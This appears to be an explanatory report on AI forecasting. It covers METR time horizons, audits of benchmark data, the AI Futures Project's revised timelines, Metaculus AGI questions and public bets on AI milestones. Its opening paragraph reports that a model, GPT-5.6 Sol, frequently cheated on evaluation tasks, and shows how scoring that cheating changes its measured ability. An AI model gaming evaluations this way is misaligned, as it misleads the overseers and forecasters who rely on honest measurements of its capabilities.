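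The scoring rule made a much larger difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model that cheated so often in June. Metavert gives the model's time horizon as about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. At the pace reported in November, the time horizon would take well over a year to grow from the lowest figure to the highest. METR did not endorse any of the three figures.

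Computation budgets can also change which model scores highest, because some models gain more than others from extra attempts or longer reasoning. When an AI system grades the answers, using a different grader can change the scores of the same answers. Costa cites research on both effects and argues that a forecast should specify the exact model, test version, harness, budget and grader.

### Costa's audit of the public record

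Costa originally wanted to forecast AI milestones from trends in computing power, but found that the public data couldn't support this without strong assumptions. The audit covers 62 AI systems, using evidence available on 12 August 2026. Of these, 43 have an estimate of the computation used in training, 26 have a METR time horizon, and only seven have both.

The estimates of training computation and the time horizons barely overlap because they cover different kinds of model. All 35 open-weight systems, which anyone can download, have computation estimates, but none has a time horizon in the audit. All 26 time horizons belong to closed systems, and most of their developers, including those of every closed system from 2026 in the sample, don't disclose enough to estimate the computation. A forecaster who ignores the missing systems assumes that companies that withhold this information turn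 computation into ability in the same way as those that disclose it.

The gap results partly from the change of suite. METR had published time horizons for open-weight models such as DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on its original suite, but Costa used the estimates from the new one.

Costa also found that 52 of the 71 quantitative results in the record, or 73%, came from METR. Any bias in METR's tasks or methods may affect all 52, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. The exact share is less meaningful because Costa chose the systems for a study of computation and capability, not as a representative sample. The 52 results also match two figures, the 50% and 80% time horizons, for each of the 26 systems. If each system counted once, METR's share would be 58%.

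The audit then compared seven systems that METR had measured on both versions of its suite. Costa fitted a line to the logarithms of their time horizons:

$$\log_2 h_{\text{new}} = \alpha + \beta \log_2 h_{\text{old}}$$

In this formula, $\beta$ is the slope of the line. A slope of 1 would mean that the new version multiplied every time horizon by the same amount, which wouldn't affect the doubling time. Costa found a slope of 1.206. A doubling on the old version therefore corresponds to a 2.3-fold increase on the new one, and progress looks about 20% faster even though the models are the same. Similarly, METR's estimate of the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131 when it changed the suite.

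Seven systems are too few to establish the size of this effect. The 95% confidence interval for the slope runs from 1.021 to 1.390, so the new version might exaggerate growth by anywhere from 2% to 39% relative to the old one. The calculation also treats the old time horizons as exact, although one of them had an interval of about 2 to 21 hours. Costa estimates that reliably detecting a slope of 1.1 would take about 31 systems.

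The result also depends heavily on two old models, both versions of GPT-4, which had by far the shortest time horizons. Repeating the calculation with the seven pairs of time horizons in METR's January announcement gives a slope of 1.26, but leaving out the GPT-4 models reduces it to 1.03. With only five models left, any slope from about 0.6 to 1.5 would be plausible. So there is good evidence that the new suite lowered GPT-4's results relative to those of later models, but very little evidence about whether it changed the apparent pace of progress among the later ones.

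### Possible repairs

The most direct fix is to test many of the same systems on both versions of a benchmark. The systems should cover the whole range of ability, or a few unusual models will determine the result, as in METR's case. But old models can be hard to retest. METR estimated new time horizons for only 14 of 33 models. Some were no longer available, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed large changes to the harness. Costa suggests repeatedly testing a fixed group of open-weight models, which researchers can keep even if the developer withdraws them.

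Statistical linking, as in the Epoch Capabilities Index, requires fewer models to have taken both tests in any particular pair. Ho and colleagues still had to exclude models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. They also think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them yet. Statistical linking also can't fix bad tests, because faulty questions and unusual harnesses affect the scores it uses.

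Whether a harder test separates models better can also depend on the scale used for scores. Costa compared six models' scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. The slope of MMLU-Pro scores against MMLU scores was 1.31 in percentages, which suggests that the new test widens the differences between models, but 0.98 in log-odds, which suggests that it doesn't. Log-odds spread out scores near the maximum, so a rise from 98% to 99% counts as much as one from 50% to 67%. That seems better suited to nearly saturated tests, but six models are too few to show which scale is right. MMLU-Pro also has different questions and requires more demanding reasoning, so the two tests may not measure quite the same ability.

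Linking might also reduce the need to time people on tasks. *BRIDGE* (2026) estimates each task's difficulty from which models solve it, then converts the difficulty into human time. It estimates that time horizons double about every six months, close to METR's long-run figure. The conversion assumes that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian found that this was roughly true of METR's tasks, except those that take people between 2 and 30 minutes. Nobody can yet check this assumption for tasks much longer than any that people have completed under timed conditions.

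Keeping questions private makes leaks less likely. METR runs its private tasks on open-weight models only through companies that agree not to keep the data. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions. It also conflicts with linking. Linking works best if the new test includes old questions, but each reuse gives those questions another chance to leak.

Using several indicators protects against the faults of any one test if the indicators differ enough. The Epoch index predicts METR's time horizons well, with an $R^2$ of 0.85, but both rely heavily on technical tasks such as programming and mathematics, so their agreement is weak evidence about other kinds of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch AI's standard for its employees, not even the two with the highest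 scores on its index.

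## How forecasters revise their dates

Forecasters change their dates when new models come out, data is corrected or benchmarks become outdated. A good forecast should change when there is news, so a changed date doesn't prove that the old one was careless, although people often assume it does. If people could have predicted the direction of the change, that is better evidence of carelessness.

### The rule for coherent revision

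Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that AI will pass some exam by 2028, and a major new model is due next month. If the model does well, the forecaster will raise the probability to 50%. If it does badly, the forecaster will lower it to 10%. If both results are equally likely, the average of the two future probabilities is 30%, the same as today's. In general,

$$P_{\text{now}} = \sum_i q_i P_i$$

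where $q_i$ is the chance of each possible piece of news and $P_i$ is the probability the forecaster would hold after it. Someone who says 30% today but expects to say 40% next month, whatever happens, already has reason to say 40%.

A single revision, even a large one, is not a sign of error. But a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster reacts too little to each piece of news. Short runs can also happen by chance. If each revision is equally likely to go either way, three in a row will go the same way one time in four, and five in a row one time in 16.

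Small moves in one direction can also be coherent if a rare large move balances them. Suppose a milestone has a 12% chance of arriving this year, spread evenly over the months. There is a 6% chance that it arrives in the first six months, which would raise the forecast to 100%. If it doesn't, the forecast for the year falls to about 6.4%. The average of these two outcomes, weighted by their likelihood, is still 12%, even though the forecaster will revise downwards 94% of the time.

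A forecaster's median date for a milestone moves later as time passes without it, even if the forecaster learns nothing else. If the milestone has a 10% chance of arriving each year, the median is about 6.6 years away, and it is still about 6.6 years away after a year without the milestone, so the median date moves a year later each year. If the milestone is instead certain to arrive between 2026 and 2036, with every date equally likely, the median date moves only six months later for each year that passes without it.

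### The AI Futures Project's dates

The best-documented series of revisions comes from the AI Futures Project, led by Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work at OpenAI. In April 2025, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) described a future in which a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027 and superintelligence follows within the year. A superhuman coder can do any programming task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply.

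The group's 2027 date was its mode, the single most likely year, though many readers took it as the median. If the chance of arrival is 25% in 2027, 20% in 2028 and 15% in 2029, with the rest spread over later years, the mode is 2027 but the median is in 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* criticizes *The Guardian* and other newspapers for exaggerating the delay by comparing the old mode with results from a new model. The newspapers also attributed those results to Kokotajlo, although they came from his colleague Eli Lifland's settings.

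The table shows the two forecasters' medians. "AGI" here means AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| Summer 2025 | AGI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | AGI | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
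| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 |

Before 2025, both had mostly moved earlier. Lifland's AGI median went from 2060 in 2021 to 2050, 2038, 2035, 2032 and then 2031. Five moves in one direction are weak evidence that he was adjusting too slowly. In 2021 he deliberately leaned towards late dates because he thought people in AI safety were biased towards early ones. In July 2022 he wrote that he had "badly underestimated" progress on MATH and MMLU. He no longer remembers exactly why he made some of the later changes, so nobody can check whether he could have made them sooner.

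Kokotajlo's AGI median stayed at 2027 from December 2022 to January 2025. Two years without AGI should by themselves have pushed it later, so keeping it at 2027 meant he expected faster progress than before. Over the next year, he moved it about three and a half years later. If the yearly chance of AGI were constant, the passing of time would explain only one of those years. He also cited slower progress than he had expected and an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work. In July 2025, Lifland moved his forecast to a later date after correcting errors in the group's model and after METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down.

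### New evidence in April 2026

In December 2025 the group released a new model with a new milestone, the automated coder. This milestone is reached when a leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. It is a slightly lower bar than the superhuman coder, so switching to it makes the forecast date a little earlier even without new evidence.

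Three months later, both forecasters moved their dates for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives faster growth in METR's time horizons as a main reason. Kokotajlo shortened his assumed doubling time from 5.5 months to four, while Lifland assumed 4.5. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon an automated coder would need from three years of work to one.

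By a rough calculation, about three quarters of the change in Kokotajlo's date came from the shorter doubling time and a quarter from Kokotajlo's judgement of how much ability is enough. Opus 4.6 had an 80% time horizon of about 70 minutes. Reaching three working years, at about 2,000 hours each, takes 12.3 doublings, which is 68 months at the old pace and 49 at the new one. Lowering the requirement to one year shortens the wait by another six months. The group's model is more complicated, and its date moved by about 18 months, compared with 25 in this calculation.

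Even the change in doubling time only partly reflected new evidence about AI. Switching to a new task suite had by itself cut METR's estimate from 5.4 months to 4.3, which accounts for most of the revision. The group also cited newly tested models that continued the faster trend, and the rapid spread of programming agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code.

Whether a result should change a forecast depends on what the forecaster expected. By July, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, had shortened his AGI timelines by about a year. He explains in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (Wiblin, 2026) that METR's chart played no part, because he had already expected time horizons to double every four months. He was surprised by how soon AI agents became useful and how fast AI companies' revenue grew. He also dropped an argument for later dates.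 In January he had thought AI was improving largely by using more and more computation per answer, which would eventually make it too expensive. Redwood Research then found that the cost of successful AI work on METR's tasks had stayed at around 3% of the human cost.

### A new model in August 2026

By August the group was dissatisfied with basing its dates on time horizons. Nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder needs, or whether any finite one is enough. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead therefore added two other methods in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). One extrapolates AI companies' revenue, which had grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The other, which they prefer, extrapolates how much AI speeds up programming at the leading companies.

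A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the simplest version of this method assumes that the amount above 1 grows exponentially:

$$U(t) = 1 + (U_0 - 1)\,2^{t/d}$$

$U_0$ is today's speed-up and $d$ is the doubling time. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and a speed-up of 20 for an automated coder. The speed-up minus 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months. The table shows how the date changes with other inputs.

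| Speed-up in August 2026 | Doubling time | Automated coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | May 2028 |
| 2 | 3.5 months | November 2027 |
| 4 | 5 months | September 2027 |
| 1.04 | 5 months | Spring 2030 |

None of these inputs is well measured. The speed-up of 4 is the average answer in a survey of Anthropic's staff, and 1.04 is the low end of METR's second developer study, which probably understated the benefit. The 3.5-month doubling time comes from comparing the staff survey with an earlier one, after a correction for an unusually strong model. But the earlier figure was the median answer from heavy users of Claude Code and the later one was a geometric mean, so part of the apparent growth may be due to the change in method.

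The full model allows AI to speed up AI research, and Kokotajlo's final median was November 2027. Lifland's was January 2030. Brendan Halstead, who was publishing a forecast for the first time, gave January 2029. Kokotajlo became somewhat more confident because the three methods gave him similar dates. This agreement is weak support for those dates, because he chose the inputs for all three methods. The AI Futures Project acknowledges that its forecasters may have unconsciously picked values that confirmed their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results first.

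The forecasters' ranges differed much more than their medians. Kokotajlo's 90th percentile was April 2030, Halstead's January 2050 and Lifland's October 2070. If November 2027 passes without an automated coder and Kokotajlo learns nothing else, his new median should be his old 75th percentile, which is before April 2030. If January 2030 passes without one, Lifland's median should also move to his old 75th percentile, but that could be many years later. The AI Futures Project predicted in a reply to a reader that slow progress might make its forecasters less certain, because the remaining probability would be spread over more years.

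The August update also changed what the dates meant. Some of the forecasters had allowed for the possibility that governments would slow AI down, and others had not. From then on, they all assumed when giving dates that AI would develop as fast as is technically feasible. For example, a forecaster might put the chance of an automated coder by 2029 at 50% without a deliberate slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of a slowdown at 40%. The overall probability is then 34%, and adopting the new convention would raise the forecast to 50% without any change in the forecaster's beliefs about AI.

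### The November 2026 revision

On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers of this kind than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would match top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

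This revision was larger than it looks from the dates in the table, because a superhuman AI researcher is a harder milestone than an automated coder. In August Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, had given a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

Lifland and colleagues reacted strongly because the estimated speedup from AI was much larger than the August model had led them to expect. If AI causes about 80% of the doubling in Anthropic's pace, as METR guessed, then on a logarithmic scale it speeds up progress by a factor of $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's settings, the August model had given less than a 4% chance to a factor that high by November. But the actual factor might be much lower. At the low end of METR's range, a total acceleration of 1.3, AI's contribution would be only about 1.2.

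The forecasters used several methods to calculate new dates. Most gave dates between July and December 2027, but extrapolating the reported speed-up of work gave mid-2028. They also went back to the futures their existing model had simulated and kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026. In those simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. The median moved later when they also required a speed-up of only 1.2-fold in May, because that implied slower growth than in most of the remaining simulations.

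This filtering is the correct way to revise if the model is sound. But a model that gave what happened a probability below 4% may be wrong, and the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues looked for explanations of the failure but couldn't reach strong conclusions. They also warned that they had written the update quickly and might have made errors.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that people are revising their forecasts too quickly. Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but points out that they concern the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI much later often accept that AI may soon automate that research, but doubt that it would then quickly master other fields, where data may be hard to collect. METR's report contains no evidence about that step, so it supports the 2027 date for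 an automated AI researcher better than the 35% to 65% chance of AI that matches experts in every field. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic's progress sped up partly because the company had more computing power for experiments.

### Grading *AI 2027*

The group also revises its dates by comparing actual progress with the scenario's pace. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on measurable predictions was at about 65% of that pace. They raised this to about 75% in July, and the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90% in August.

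The result depends on how the group combines the predictions. Averaging across categories gave between 58% and 66% in February. Counting each prediction separately gave higher figures, a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, where the scenario had done well. The group prefers the category averages because computing power is easier to predict than what AI will do with it.

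The group also changed its set of predictions between the two gradings. In August it dropped its older predictions about benchmarks and computing power, and graded AI's speed-up of software research separately for public and internal models. Progress on that measure was much slower than on the others, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate for early 2025. The largest error was in a survey measure of public concern about AI, which had not risen. The group also saw no sign that the Chinese government had merged the country's AI projects, which happens by mid-2026 in the scenario. But the best Chinese models were about seven months behind the American ones, close to the six months in the scenario.

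Small differences in pace noticeably change the date. The group calculated that an automated coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace and in early 2028 at 60%. Both dates are consistent with the milestone arriving about 20 months after the scenario's publication at full pace. On that basis, the August range of 70% to 90% corresponds to dates between February and August 2027.

In November the group used yet another measure, how much AI was speeding up AI research overall, and found reality five months ahead of the scenario. The shift from behind schedule in August to ahead of it in November came from the change in measure. The August grades covered many public measures, while the November figure came from METR's estimate for a single company. Both are reasonable ways to judge the scenario, but the two results don't form a trend.

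### Forecasters with later dates

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, gave the most distant dates in the original *AI 2027* forecasts. It expected a superhuman coder in 2032, because of bottlenecks in research, companies' commercial priorities and government intervention. The scenario team moved towards this view during 2025 and away from it in early 2026. FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) brought the company's median forward by only one year, to 2031.

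The update was mainly a response to events that resembled the scenario, such as the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model. FutureSearch admits that it is hard to grade a story for accuracy. A dispute between a company and the government is also weak evidence of when AI will be able to program, and might delay it. FutureSearch's date of 2031 allows for government intervention, so it isn't directly comparable with the AI Futures Project's dates since August, and some of the gap may come from a disagreement about politics.

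The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind more sharply. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. He cited METR's report and rapid progress in fields where computers can check the answers. His opinion of existing models changed less. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), he still says they lack basic learning abilities and can't simply take over all office work. He now expects automated research to compress a great deal of progress into one year.

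*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people reconsidering their dates after METR's report, including Patel, the AI Futures Project and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. These forecasters were partly reacting to the same document, so their moving at once is weaker confirmation than it appears. If METR's estimate is too high, many of them will have made the same mistake.

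Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, still has a median of 2040 for full automation. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Erdil gives about a 20% chance that, before 2029, AI will surpass every human expert through an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. They agreed that the difference is not huge and that either probability is high enough to require serious planning. Their medians make them look further apart because Erdil's forecast has a long tail of later dates.

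Forecasters can also disagree about dates while expecting the same test scores. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives Lifland and Mechanize as an example. Someone may expect AGI late because they think benchmarks are a poor guide to it, rather than because they expect scores to rise slowly, so new records should barely change their forecast. Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game sold on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. Missing these targets would be a reason for later dates, but the 2040 median could still be right if AI meets them.

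### Scheduled updates and conditional forecasts

Forecasters who revise only after dramatic news may miss slow changes, and their readers can't tell whether an old date is still current. Regular updates reduce both problems. The AI Futures Project planned quarterly updates, but the second was delayed until mid-August because the group was busy with other work. The November update followed METR's report by five days. On a fixed quarterly schedule, it would have come either before the report or weeks after it, leaving readers with the August dates in the meantime.

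In their review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues warn that annual assessments would be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s. They recommend following several indicators continuously and agreeing in advance on events that would trigger a reassessment. Their examples include an AI that completes software projects of several weeks on its own and the substantial automation of more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners should revisit the assumptions behind scenarios with late dates.

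Agreeing on triggers in advance makes it harder to explain away inconvenient news, but the triggers need resolution criteria as precise as a forecast's. Planners could reasonably disagree about whether Greenblatt's agents, which wrote months' worth of low-quality code, had already met the first trigger. Judging the second requires a definition of "substantial" automation and data that only AI companies have. Sarma and colleagues recommend that companies develop standard ways to monitor this automation.

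Sarma and colleagues also want forecasters to answer conditional questions, such as how a date would change under a different investment policy or an international agreement. An official told only that an event has a 20% chance of happening doesn't learn whether any decision would change that chance. The AI Futures Project's August model can be used to answer some of these questions, because it can estimate the effect of policies that limit computing power.

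A conditional forecast is easier to interpret if the forecaster also publishes the probability of the condition and a forecast for the case where it fails. Readers can then calculate the overall probability and tell whether a revision reflects a new view of AI or of politics. Conditional forecasts are harder to score, however. The group's 2027 date for a superhuman AI researcher is conditional on no deliberate slowdown, and in the same update the group calls for an industry-wide pause. If companies agree to one, the date cannot be tested.

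## Fixed criteria that no longer fit the question

The AI Futures Project changed its milestone, its method and its assumptions about politics within a year, so its dates are hard to compare. A forecaster could avoid this by setting exact criteria at the start and keeping them. But after a few years, fixed criteria may no longer measure what people wanted to know, because AI, the tests and the organisations that run them keep changing.

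### Metaculus's question on weakly general AI

Metaculus is a website where anyone can submit forecasts, and it publishes the crowd's median. One of its best-known questions, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 18 January 2020, a few months before OpenAI released GPT-3. It asks when one system will meet a list of conditions set in 2020, but people often quote the answer as a date for AGI.

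| Condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the type that would win the Loebner Prize's silver medal | The contest no longer exists, and people dispute which other tests count |
| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas | Very probably met |
| Reach the 75th percentile in the mathematics part of the SAT, from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | Ability far exceeded, but outsiders can't check the training data |
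| Learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | No accepted result |
| Do all of this as one unified system | Probably met, depending on what "unified" means |

The Loebner Prize was a yearly contest in which judges chatted with people and programs and tried to tell them apart. Its organisers dropped the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest. Metaculus opened another question about it, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal* (2021), two years after the last contest. The few people who answered gave a median date of July 2031, and Metaculus resolved the question as "ambiguous" in March 2025.

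Other Turing tests could replace the contest, but they vary in difficulty. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as meeting this condition. Metaculus's administrators had read the condition more strictly, as a test in which informed judges actively try to expose the machine. On a similar question at Manifold, a play-money prediction market, a trader pointed out that someone also has to bother to run the test, and that AI companies train their models not to pass as human.

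Winograd schemas are sentences with an ambiguous pronoun, such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big". A program has to work out what is too big. The designers wanted a test that required understanding and that programs couldn't pass using statistics from large collections of text. Cohn, a computer scientist writing for the OECD, notes that such statistics worked far better than anyone had expected. A system could therefore pass the test without the understanding it was designed to require.

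The SAT condition has the opposite problem. A system that has saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, as OpenAI reports for GPT-6 Astra, doesn't need to have seen the answers to pass the SAT. But the leading models train on huge amounts of web text, which may well include more than ten SAT papers, and their developers don't publish a list of what they train on.

In February 2026, Mollick considered Montezuma's Revenge the only condition left. Current models may well meet it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports that finishing the puzzle game cost $571. At the same hourly price, 100 hours of Montezuma's Revenge would cost about $2,400, so expense is hardly the obstacle. Success at one game doesn't guarantee success at another, though. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a 141-hour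 Minecraft test in which the same model got further than any other AI, but an explosion set it back by hours.

The requirement for a unified system was meant to rule out a bundle of specialised programs. Critics have pointed out that a company could train a single language model specifically on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and the 1980s Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. That model would arguably satisfy the wording, even if the training made it no better at anything else. Meanwhile, a far more capable model doesn't qualify until somebody has it play the Atari game.

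### What the crowd's dates measure

The Decoder reports that the median forecast was 2050 in early 2020 and later fell from October 2042 to January 2026 within about a year. Since then it has mostly moved later.

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the probability |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 2026 | 2025 to 2029 |
| Mid-2025 | 7 February 2027 | November 2025 to December 2029 |
| June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | November 2026 to March 2032 |
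| July 2026 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |

Between February 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast moved at least 18 months later. In the same period, AI won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad and METR's time horizons grew several times over. The passing of time alone could explain 16 months of the delay, but only if this progress hadn't raised the monthly chance of meeting the conditions at all.

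A better explanation is that the forecast depends on more than AI's abilities. The probability that the question resolves within a year is

$$P(\text{resolved}) = P(\text{able}) \times P(\text{tested and accepted} \mid \text{able})$$

Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure that some system could meet every condition, but sees only a 30% chance that anyone will run the tests and Metaculus will accept the results. The forecast is then about 29%. A reader who takes this as a forecast of AI's abilities would conclude that the forecaster is sceptical about AI, when nearly all the doubt is about the testing.

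The latest median shown on Metaculus is 3 September 2027, nearly ten months earlier than the June figure, although the conditions were the same. The site showed the same figures in October as in July, so they may have been out of date. The question was still unresolved.

### The stricter question

Metaculus's companion question is about the first "general" AI system, rather than the first "weakly general" one. The system has to pass a two-hour Turing test that includes images and sound as well as text, and assemble a complicated model car from instructions. It also has to average 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject, and score 90% on interview-level programming problems from the APPS benchmark. The median forecast on Metaculus was February 2033 in June 2026 and 8 November 2030 by July.

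This question is much harder than the weaker one because of its robot condition, but several of its thresholds have similar faults. The best models' MMLU scores are close to 90%, so a few errors in the official answers could determine whether a model passes. APPS also has a flaw that lets some incorrect programs pass.

The rules, as Manifold reproduces them, make a verdict easier to reach by allowing three ways to settle the question. A system can meet all the criteria in a demonstration, its developers can make a "confident credible statement" that it could, or a committee of the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author can decide by majority vote. A statement from the developers could settle the question even if nobody runs the tests, but the developers have a stake in the answer.

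Even these conditions may not amount to AGI. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* gave a 76% chance that they are too weak. The market had only seven traders, so this figure is little more than a collection of opinions, and the market's author will settle it by judging whether the system deserves to be called AGI.

Metaculus forecasts also suggest that people read the two questions differently. On a third question, about how long after weak AGI the first superintelligent AI will appear, the median forecast was 28.1 months. Added to the weak question's median, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for general AI. Different people answered the three questions, and medians don't add up exactly, so this doesn't prove that any individual is inconsistent.

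Other forecasts have the same faults when they rely on Metaculus to settle them. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, an AI safety researcher offers $1,000 against $100 that AGI will arrive within five years, and agrees to settle the bet by a Metaculus question. If nobody runs the tests the question requires, the researcher could lose even if AGI exists.

### The bet between Barnett, Besiroglu and their critics

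In 2022 Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, who study AI progress, thought some people in AI safety were exaggerating how soon dangerous AI would arrive. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, they listed seven possible events and bet that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026. Barnett later reviewed the list and found most of it much weaker than he had thought.

| Event | Barnett's later view |
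|---|---|
| Over 80% on every MMLU subject | Guessing alone scores 25%, and the trend pointed above 90% within a few years |
| A training run of more than 10³⁰ operations, or on hardware costing $1 billion | The existing trend would easily reach this |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems need only standard methods |
| Over 80% on competition-level APPS problems | Programs could pass the tests without being correct |
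| Gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad | Probably easier than experts had suggested |
| A robot that reliably washes and puts away dishes at near-human speed | Still a good choice |
| Fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles by Tesla's self-driving software | Most people drive further than this in a lifetime |

The criteria were detailed. The dishwashing robot, for example, had to have an error rate below 1% and take less than 120% of the average human time. This precision didn't help much, because those who wrote the criteria hadn't looked closely at what they were measuring. Barnett downloaded the MATH problems only after an AI had unexpectedly done well on them. He also learned that the earlier record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2, a small and already outdated model. This helps explain why the forecasters in Steinhardt's tournament, who started from the same record, were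 so far off.

The number of events made the bet riskier than it looked. If each of the seven had a 20% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least two would be

$$1 - 0.8^7 - 7(0.2)(0.8^6) \approx 42\%$$

If the events always happened together, the figure would be 20%. The real figure was probably in between, since better language models would help with several of the events but not with washing dishes.

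One person accepted the 2026 bet, at $500 each. Another accepted a 2030 version, risking $1,500 to win $500. That bet makes money on average only if the chance of at least two events is above 75%. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet but took it because of those odds. Taking a bet doesn't necessarily show which outcome someone thinks is more likely.

Barnett conceded the bet in March 2023 and Besiroglu in December, long before either deadline. When he conceded, Barnett said he hadn't lost yet but almost certainly would. GPT-4 had just averaged 86.4% on MMLU, but the bet required more than 80% in every subject. Observers later counted the benchmark and mathematics conditions as met, and the robot and self-driving conditions as still open.

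The bet didn't settle the original dispute. Barnett's median date for AI that does very well on college exams moved from about 2030 to 2025. His median for AI that radically transforms human life, which was closer to the subject of the dispute, moved from about 2070 to 2047. He expected a long delay between good test scores and large effects on the world, partly because of regulation and possible wars. Several readers had objected from the start that the bet didn't contradict the post it answered, which had claimed only a chance above 30%.

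### Marcus against Brundage

In December 2024, *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* set out a bet between Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks intended to test something closer to general intelligence. If AI can do at least eight by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. At those stakes, Brundage has to be more than about 91% sure of winning for the bet to be worthwhile. In January 2025, forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him only a 17% chance.

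| Task | Evidence by late 2026, or what the judges must settle |
|---|---|
| Follow a new film, explain it and know when to laugh | How a machine would show that it knows when to laugh |
| Answer questions about a new novel that go beyond the literal text | How many mistakes "reliably" allows |
| Write engaging obituaries and short biographies without invented facts | Newer models invent fewer facts, but still invent some |
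| Learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours | Strong but uneven results |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases | Invented cases are easy to check, persuasiveness isn't |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | AI writes much larger programs, but proving that one has no bugs is hard |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre books | Literary judgement |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Literary judgement |
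| Make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help | AI has helped to solve famous mathematical problems; whether these count, and how much people contributed |
| Turn published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check | AI has written very long checked proofs; the bet requires success on 20 papers out of 20 |

Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as within reach of ordinary adults, two as expert work and four as the limit of what the most able people can do. An AI that did all six easier tasks would still need to do two of the hardest four. One reader objected that the hardest tasks go beyond AGI, since very few people could write a Pulitzer-calibre book.

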